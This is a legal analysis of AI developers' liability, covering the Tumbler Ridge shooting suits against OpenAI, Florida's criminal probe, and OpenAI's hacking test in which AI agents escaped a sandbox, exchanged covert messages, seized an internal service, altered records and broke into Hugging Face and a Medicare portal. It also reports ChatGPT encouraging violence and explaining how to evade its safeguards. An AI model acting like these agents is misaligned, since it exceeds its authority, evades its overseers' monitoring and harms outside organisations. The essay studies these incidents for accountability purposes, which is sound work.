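| June 2025: OpenAI closes the account | The user had broken its rules, and banned users sometimes come back | Watch for a new account | Admitted |
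| By February 2026: the shooter uses a second account | Nothing about this account until after the shooting, according to OpenAI | Detect the account and close it | Second account and failed detection admitted; negligent failure to act alleged |

O'Leary's letter also says that "several months ago" OpenAI worked with outside experts to refine its criteria for referrals, which now allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria the company would have referred the account. This helps OpenAI, because it suggests that the June conversations lacked some of those details. But OpenAI did this work several months before 26 February, and so before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody applied them to accounts that the company had recently closed for violence.

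The date also affects which evidence a plaintiff can use. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements the defendant made after the injury, because allowing this would discourage improvements. This restriction doesn't apply to changes made before the injury.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Neither the apology nor the letter contains an admission that the law required alerting the police.

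### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In its September motions, it said that the witnesses and records were in British Columbia and that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California.

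On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company's two main arguments are that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

The speech argument has some force, but *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) weighs against it. A man had murdered three people with the help of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI concedes no such intent, so although *Rice* shows that instructions can count as unlawful help,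 it does not settle whether ChatGPT's did.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to regulate speech. He told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear, and he worries that overly strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on the motions to dismiss had been reported. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had ruled only on secrecy. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She let the parties propose a way to keep sealed the passages with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons. She also described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the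 cases. The dispute therefore covers the chatbot's answers as well as the decision about the police.

### How civil aiding and abetting works

The leading modern authority is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to certain terrorist acts. ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and the companies knew it.

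Congress had told courts to follow an older case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch was a professional burglar who killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam, during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years while he grew rich on stolen goods. She kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales. She did not know about the murder or that night's burglary. The court still held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she helped make profitable.

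*Halberstam* requires a plaintiff to prove three things:

1. somebody whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused the injury;
2. the defendant was generally aware, when helping, of having a role in unlawful activity; and
3. the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

Courts consider six factors when deciding whether the help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The Supreme Court warned in *Taamneh* against treating these as a checklist. They are meant to identify conscious and culpable participation in the wrong.

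A plaintiff also needs less evidence of guilty knowledge when the defendant gave more help. If a locksmith opens the victim's front door for a burglar, fairly modest evidence of guilty knowledge may be enough. A café that sells the burglar breakfast has contributed almost nothing, so the plaintiff would need strong evidence that the owner meant to assist the burglary.

The platforms were more like the café. They had given ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its videos to interested viewers as they did any other content. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, or even that the gunman had ever used them. Most of the complaint was about the companies' failure to remove ISIS, and the Court found no duty requiring them to do so. All nine justices ruled for the platforms, but they left room for a different result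 where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

The Court applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued American gun manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. Federal law shields gun manufacturers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had taken part in the dealers' crimes. It alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, failed to tighten their distribution rules, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

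Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, found this insufficient. Because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, it had to meet a higher standard for its broad accusation. She added that failing to act is rarely aiding and abetting unless the defendant has an independent duty to act.

Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so they don't control a claim under state tort law. But California's rule is similar. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a case about executives who had allegedly looted their company, a state appeals court held that a bank is liable for assisting a wrong only if it actually knows of that specific wrong, and that a general awareness of wrongdoing by its customers is not enough. If the bank does know, even ordinary transactions can count as substantial assistance.

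### The complaints under that test

The first element is easy to establish, since Van Rootselaar plainly committed a wrong. The plaintiffs also have a much stronger case on knowledge than Alassaf's family or Mexico, because they can point to one user, one account and one attack, and to employees who had reviewed the conversations. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, filed a separate claim in British Columbia in March. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event.

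Still, OpenAI could have known that a particular person was dangerous without knowing what crime she would commit. Nobody has shown that the reviewers knew she would attack this school, or when. The *Casey* court would probably require more than a belief that she might shoot someone. Hamilton's knowledge was general too, but she knew that burglaries were taking place, and she helped run the business that depended on them.

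The help is harder to prove:

| *Halberstam* factor | Hamilton | The platforms in *Taamneh* | OpenAI, on the plaintiffs' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Burglaries that needed someone to handle the proceeds | An attack on a nightclub | A shooting for which advice on weapons could be useful |
| Amount of help | Years of bookkeeping and secretarial work | Ordinary accounts and recommendations | Answers about weapons and encouragement of violent thoughts |
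| Presence | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Relationship | Lived with the burglar | Distant, as with any user | A customer who treated the chatbot as a confidante |
| State of mind | Wanted the business to succeed | Indifferent | Reviewers saw a threat and leaders put the company's image first |
| Duration | Five years | Years, but with no link to this attack | Months, across two accounts |

Deciding not to call the police and failing to notice the second account are both inaction, which *Smith & Wesson* makes a poor basis for aiding and abetting. On OpenAI's version of the facts, the failure to notice the second account wasn't wilful blindness either, because the company's detection system missed the user and the company didn't deliberately avoid finding her.

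The chatbot's answers are a better candidate. CP24 summarises reports by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and explained how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, she received more specific help than the open accounts that ISIS had. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jay Edelson, contrasted this with a person asking Google where to buy a gun.

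But OpenAI's employees may not have known about her while ChatGPT was helping. If it gave the advice in May 2025, that was before the flag, when no employee yet had reason to worry about her. If it gave the advice in November, on the second account, then according to OpenAI no employee knew that she was back. Knowledge and assistance clearly overlap only between the flag and the ban, and the company ended that period by closing her first account. Alassaf's family, by contrast, could at least say that the platforms had knowingly continued to serve ISIS.

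The plaintiffs might reply that OpenAI knew in June that she was dangerous, knew that banned users return, and kept offering a model that it knew would encourage them. That model is GPT-4o, which the Gebala complaint in California describes as built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. The accusation is serious, but it combines specific knowledge of a person with general knowledge of a product. It fits a product defect claim better, since that claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew about any particular user. Aiding and abetting looks like the weakest of the three main claims, even though the June review seems most damning to OpenAI on that claim.

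### A duty to warn is a different claim

Aiding and abetting requires helping to cause the harm, but a person who gave no help can still be liable for breaching a duty to warn. American law normally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, so the plaintiffs need an exception.

The lawsuits rely on a California case about psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must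 take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That answers only part of the claim, because California's statute also protects therapists by limiting their liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A company outside the statute doesn't automatically have a therapist's duty, but it doesn't get that protection either.

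For other defendants, California courts ask whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person, and then whether policy reasons weigh against imposing a duty. A chatbot company has no obvious relationship with the children at a school in Canada. Its relationship with the user is a more promising basis for a duty, since the company could read her conversations and end her access. But an email provider can do much the same, and courts have not treated that as enough to make the provider liable for its customers' crimes.

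The main policy objection is that a duty to report would produce many mistaken reports. In an invented example, a service has 500 million users, and one in 10 million, or 50 people, is planning an attack. The service reports all 50 but also wrongly reports one in 100,000 innocent users, or about 5,000 people. Only about 1% of its reports to the police would then concern a real attacker, and officers would visit thousands of innocent people because of something they wrote for a novel or while upset.

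This is a good argument against a duty to report every flag. It is weaker against the narrower duty these facts suggest, which would arise only when trained reviewers had read the conversations and judged the threat credible. The alleged recommendation is therefore the most important disputed entry in the knowledge table. If the reviewers did urge calling the police, OpenAI can hardly say the danger was impossible to recognise, but its defence is much better if they agreed that the threshold had not been met.

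The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and in *Tarasoff* the police had spoken to the killer and released him.

### Florida's criminal version

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a similar case, a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Investigators say the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and about when and where the campus would be crowded.

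Under Florida law, a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, quotes Uthmeier as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

ChatGPT isn't a person, though, and a company can't be convicted based on its software's state of mind. American law normally holds a company criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, and attributes that employee's state of mind to the company. For aiding and abetting, Florida juries must find that the defendant consciously intended the crime to take place. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI knew what Ikner was planning and meant to help. In a civil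 suit over the same shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known his plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The state has subpoenaed organisation charts, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and every version of the company's policies on threats and on reporting crime, which is consistent with a search for such a person. Those records could show who was responsible for noticing threats, but they are less likely to show that anyone wanted a shooting to happen. *Just Security* found that even knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for a conviction.

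In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that has taken part in a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Penalties could include fines, restitution and court-ordered monitoring. Uthmeier argued that although "a chatbot cannot be charged", the company behind it can be.

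His office did not publish the full text or specify what a company would have to know or intend, so it is hard to tell what the offence would be. A law that required intent would leave prosecutors with the same difficulty they have now. If it required no mental state at all, a company could commit a crime through one bad answer that it had taken great care to prevent. Legislatures create such offences for things like contaminated food, usually with modest penalties, but American courts are reluctant to read a serious criminal statute that way. Recklessness would be a more defensible standard. Prosecutors would then have to show that people at the company knew its system was giving would-be attackers practical help and released it, or kept it running, without reasonable safeguards.

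### When the system acts instead of advising

Suppose a safety team has flagged a man's account for threats against his former wife. He can ask a chatbot how people trace an old address, but he then has to do the tracing himself. If he instead gives an AI agent her name and asks it to find her and book him a car to her street, the agent searches the records, picks out the right person and makes the booking.

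The AI agent has given much more help, so under the trade-off in *Taamneh* a court might accept somewhat weaker evidence of knowledge. The First Amendment defence is also much weaker, because booking a car is hard to compare to publishing a book. And the company can stop the task, which is milder than calling the police and requires no prediction about what the man will do eight months later.

The company's knowledge need not increase, because the AI agent may finish the job in two minutes, before any employee has looked at it. If an automated monitor raises an alert in that time and nobody opens it, a plaintiff will say that the company knew. The company will answer that only people can know, and that an unread alert shows at most what it should have known. What it should have known would be enough for negligence but probably not for aiding and abetting. The earlier flag makes the plaintiff's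 case stronger, since employees had already read this man's threats and left him with a tool that could act on them.

Aiding and abetting also requires that someone else did wrong. If the man had innocently asked for his old friends' addresses, and the AI agent had broken into a private database to get them, there might be no human wrongdoer whom the company helped. The database's owner would then have to sue over the company's own conduct: how it built the agent, what it allowed the agent to access, and which warnings its employees had seen.

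## OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings spread across one company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into private computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had built the models, configured the test and set the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once.

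That removes one difficulty, since OpenAI didn't depend on another company to tell it about the risks. But several groups of its employees had seen signs of trouble over the previous six weeks, and none seems to have connected the signs. Whether OpenAI "knew" depends on how the law treats facts held by different people in the same company.

### What employees saw, and what they decided

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI agent can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The report has enough dates for a knowledge table:

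| Signal | Who received it | What they knew | What they decided, and what else they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: AI agents leave each other messages and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | Both of these things had happened | No decision reported. The team could have alerted the people in charge of security. |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert | Incident responders and on-call staff | AI agents in the hacking test were exchanging messages through a shared internal service and using it to move around the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. They could have stopped it. |
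| 5 July: a second alert, after the service fails | Incident responders and their leaders | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. The leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. | They took the service offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. They could have waited until someone had compared this alert with the earlier signals. |
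| 11 to 13 July: the intrusion | Nobody, according to OpenAI | Nothing | None. Better monitoring could have alerted someone. |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | There had been an attack, by an unknown party | On 17 July OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected. It could also have checked its AI agents. |
| 19 July: a third alert | Incident responders | The hacking test was behaving unexpectedly. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. | They began stopping the test. |
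| 20 July: credentials found in the investigation match ones stolen from Hugging Face | Incident responders | OpenAI's AI agents were probably the attackers | OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. |

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. It concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It says that AI agents in an unrelated workload used other people's Hugging Face accounts in late May, but doesn't say whether any employee noticed at the time.

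Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The entries for May and June, which matter most to a claim about knowledge, therefore come only from OpenAI's own account.

### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

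A company can only learn things through people, so courts treat what its employees learn as the company's own knowledge. Lawyers call this imputation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a fact an employee knows is imputed to the company if it is material to the employee's duties, usually even if the employee told no one else. Exceptions include facts known by an employee who is secretly working against the company.

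The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June were doing the job OpenAI had given them, so what they learned counts as the company's knowledge. A court might not say the same of a payroll clerk who had overheard a conversation about the message board. On OpenAI's own account, it therefore had actual knowledge by 27 June that AI agents in a hacking test were moving through its network in a way nobody had planned. Its leaders' ignorance would not change this, but it could matter to punitive damages, because in California a company normally pays those only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong or approved it.

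Imputation applies to what people know. An AI agent is not a legal agent, so the law does not automatically treat OpenAI as knowing what its AI agents recorded. Their transcripts described the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, but according to Forlini, the company didn't learn of it until a week afterwards. An unread transcript, like an unread alert, shows at most what OpenAI should have known.

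### Adding together what several employees knew

Deciding what a company knew is harder when no single employee knew enough. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 at one branch in a little over a year, each time handing the teller several cheques for smaller amounts. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but this bank reported none of his until a grand jury subpoenaed it. Prosecutors charged it with wilfully breaking the law.

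The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew through their work, a principle called the **collective knowledge doctrine**. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among departments and can't plead innocence just because no one person had all of it.

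Applied to OpenAI, the doctrine would produce a fairly alarming total. By 7 July, its employees between them knew that:

- the test involved hacking, with safeguards off;
- some AI agents had reached the internet against the rules;
- AI agents were passing each other messages; and
- someone had taken control of an internal service during the test.

A company that knew all of this knew it was running a dangerous test, but that is only general knowledge of the danger. No employee knew that the AI agents were going to attack Hugging Face, so combining what the employees knew cannot give the company that knowledge.

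### Why courts won't add fragments into intent

Bank of New England was also about wilfulness, and there the court relied on more than combined knowledge. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't report one because he was "a good customer". Other staff thought he was a bookmaker and made no enquiries, which the court said a jury could treat as flagrant indifference to the law. (The jury acquitted both Murphy and McDonough, so only the bank was convicted.)

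The limit is clearer in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). SAIC, a contractor, had certified that it had no conflicts of interest while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against defrauding the government, alleging that this was untrue. The jury was instructed on collective knowledge and found against SAIC. The appeals court threw out the verdict, which the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) put at $6.49 million, and ordered a new trial. It held that the government could not prove a guilty state of mind by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by different officials. This limit is significant because the False Claims Act requires only reckless disregard of the truth, not intent to defraud.

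*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes two employees. One certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest, while the other knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows both facts. But neither employee has lied, and courts have generally refused to find that the company lied either.

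Nyquist and her colleagues are corporate defence lawyers, but the cases they cite support their argument. When prosecutors charged Pacific Gas and Electric over breaches of pipeline safety rules, the judge let the indictment stand even though the grand jury had been told it could consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, though, he told the jurors they could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The Justice Department has also said it doesn't want to prosecute companies for knowledge spread among their staff.

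Courts are reluctant, however, to protect a company that has deliberately kept its employees apart so that none of them learns too much. That would resemble wilful blindness, because the company would have organised itself to avoid knowing. OpenAI describes a more ordinary failure, in which its responders did not pass on what they had seen or its leaders did not grasp it. To rely on this exception, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone intended to keep the information from being shared or understood.

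### The hacking statute requires intentional access

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under the provision closest to these facts, anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information commits an offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the agents' conduct would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had done it.

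But no human accessed the servers. If the AI agents were OpenAI's instruments, then OpenAI accessed them, but prosecutors would still have to find an employee who intended that access. Employees did intend the agents to hack, but only targets that OpenAI had set up for the test. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, as when a gunman aims at one man and hits his neighbour. But the gunman was already trying to commit a crime, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test targets and so had no unlawful intent to transfer.

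Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest another route to liability. The CFAA also punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. That is plausible, but it doesn't solve the problem, because recklessness is enough only for the damage and the access itself must still be intentional.

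The two precedents they cite don't fill the gap either. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, but not the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's machines and misjudged only how fast it would spread. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner complained of damage from a remote software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to customers' cars. Both defendants meant to reach the affected computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its AI agents away from other people's computers.

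According to the dates in OpenAI's report, responders had begun stopping the test before they knew that the company's AI agents were inside Hugging Face. If OpenAI had learned this on 12 July and let the agents carry on, a jury could infer that somebody intended the access to continue.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI. The order can make a prosecution more likely, but it can't remove an element of the offence. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle in a civil suit under the CFAA, because it would have to prove a violation of the statute. The civil provision also expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. Some members of Congress have proposed changing the statute, but as it stands, the CFAA is poorly suited to an intrusion that nobody intended.

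### Negligence, and the alert of 27 June

Hugging Face would not need to prove intent in a negligence claim. Its main difficulties would be causation and the kind of loss it suffered.

OpenAI had reason to expect trouble even before the alert. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym, published on 11 May with co-authors from OpenAI. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had captured 210 "flags", the hidden strings that show an attack has worked. Only 120 counted, because the model had captured the other 90 through a different flaw from the one it was assigned. This showed that models in the test did not always keep to the route they were given. It does not prove that OpenAI saw the incident coming, as the post claims, because exploiting a different flaw in the same practice target is far less serious than breaking out of the test environment.

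The alert of 27 June is much better evidence. It came two weeks before the intrusion and concerned this test. Trained responders investigated it and traced the cause, and somebody then considered stopping the test but advised against it. OpenAI can hardly argue that it could not have seen the danger or had no practical way to control it. Pausing an internal test would have lost some time and computing, and no customer would have noticed.

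The on-call staff may have had a reasonable explanation. The activity they saw was inside OpenAI's own network, and misbehaviour is expected in a hacking test. They may not have known that another team had seen AI agents reach the internet a month earlier. But negligence is judged by what a reasonable company would have done, and a reasonable company running such a test might be expected to make sure its on-call staff get that information. The bank's complaint that it was being punished for poor communication is therefore no defence to a negligence claim, because poor communication may itself be negligent.

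Causation is harder for Hugging Face to prove. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, repaired it and told its supplier about the flaw. The AI agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI could argue that stopping the test on 27 June would only have brought the same repairs forward by a week.

Hugging Face could give two answers, the first of which is about training. According to OpenAI, the research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been in training while the old one was active. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's investigation found the company had sometimes rewarded models during training for using unintended methods. If the earlier activity taught the later agents what to do, letting it continue made the intrusion more likely.

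The better answer is that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, when it already had two alerts and the May observations, but before its leaders understood what the AI agents had been doing. The June alert matters most because it contained the fact the leaders were missing. OpenAI now says that its new monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Although OpenAI added this monitoring after the injury, a plaintiff may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI disputes that.

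The type of loss may also limit what Hugging Face can recover. In many states, including California, a plaintiff generally can't recover in negligence for purely financial harm. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not sue over customers they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face's costs are probably mostly for investigation and repair. It would argue that the AI agents interfered with its property, meaning its servers and data. OpenAI would reply that nothing was physically damaged, and that Hugging Face's own security flaws should reduce any award.

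Other developers that run similar tests now have at least constructive knowledge of the risk. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

### The Medicare breach: knowledge that came afterwards

OpenAI reviewed its old records and found another intrusion. On 18 June, nine days before the alert, an internal AI agent researching medical spending entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

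Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a full account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

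The 84 days between the breach and the email include two kinds of delay. For about the first eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI knew, as far as the documents show. A plaintiff suing over that period could argue only that the company should have checked its records sooner. For the next 29 days the security team did know, and under the doctrine of imputation its knowledge counts as OpenAI's, whoever else in the company had heard. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection.

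What OpenAI learned in August can't show that it intended anything in June or had actual knowledge in July. But if the on-call staff had received a report of the Medicare breach on 27 June, it would have been the clearest possible warning, because they would have known that an OpenAI agent had already broken into someone else's computer during a task unrelated to hacking.

Later knowledge can still matter in two ways. First, it can support a claim about the delay in warning. OpenAI knew about a security flaw at Services Australia that the agency didn't know it had. If criminals had used the flaw in late August, Australia could have argued that a prompt warning would have prevented the harm. A court would then have had to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The case for a duty is stronger than it would be for a bystander, because OpenAI's own AI agent had used the flaw. But OpenAI hadn't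 created the flaw, and American courts are more willing to require warnings about physical danger than about financial or data losses.

Second, conduct after an event can be evidence of an earlier state of mind. In *Bank of New England*, officials told the bank in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and it filed nothing until the following May. The First Circuit let the jury consider this as evidence that the bank had been indifferent all along. A month's delay while investigating is weaker evidence than nine months' silence, and OpenAI eventually came forward without a subpoena. But a plaintiff might still use the delay to argue that the company did not take harm to outsiders very seriously.

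### Investigations so far

State attorneys general have taken most of the public legal action. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen of them told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve every record of the incident. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, followed with a subpoena on 24 August. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala) explains that Marshall's office is considering whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law. A breach of that law may be easier to prove than a CFAA offence, since a company can mislead consumers about its safety practices without meaning to hack anyone.

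California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also notes reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review. As of early December 2026, none of these had produced a reported court ruling on what OpenAI knew.

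The subpoenas could fill the gaps in the knowledge table. Investigators will have to treat some records of the AI agents' actions with care because the agents altered them, but the most important evidence concerns people. Messages and call notes from 27 June should show who advised letting the test run, whether that person had heard about the internet access in May, and whether anyone disagreed.

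## Air Canada, Google and Workday: businesses that answer for their systems

The investigations into OpenAI depend heavily on which employees understood which warnings, but some claims don't need that kind of evidence. Air Canada, Google and the software company Workday have each faced a lawsuit over an automated system, and in all three the company's role and its control over the system mattered more than what anyone there knew. None of the three courts reasoned that a company is liable for its AI just as it is for its employees, and the rule about employees is hard to apply to software.

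### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

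Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". Some accounts, including *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), attribute that phrase to the airline. The defence would have been odd even for a human representative, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

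The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he relied on this and lost money. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded him $650.88.

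Moffatt did not have to prove that any employee knew of the mistake. The tribunal said little about what reasonable care would have required. It seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain how the chatbot worked, which brings negligence close to strict liability.

Air Canada said it would comply with the decision, which binds no other court. In a post to a mailing list, the law professor Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The decision is good evidence of how a judge is likely to react to the separate-entity argument, but weaker evidence of the rule a higher court would adopt.

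### Google's AI summaries

A Munich court went further, because it did not require carelessness. In January 2026, a user searched Google for a German publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Above the usual links, Google showed an AI-written summary that began with "Yes", described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. Google's system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated businesses. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, and it mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

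The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes the harm, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. Search engines normally count as indirect interferers and have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Google claimed that protection, arguing that the summary merely presented other people's information, that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, and that users could check the links themselves.

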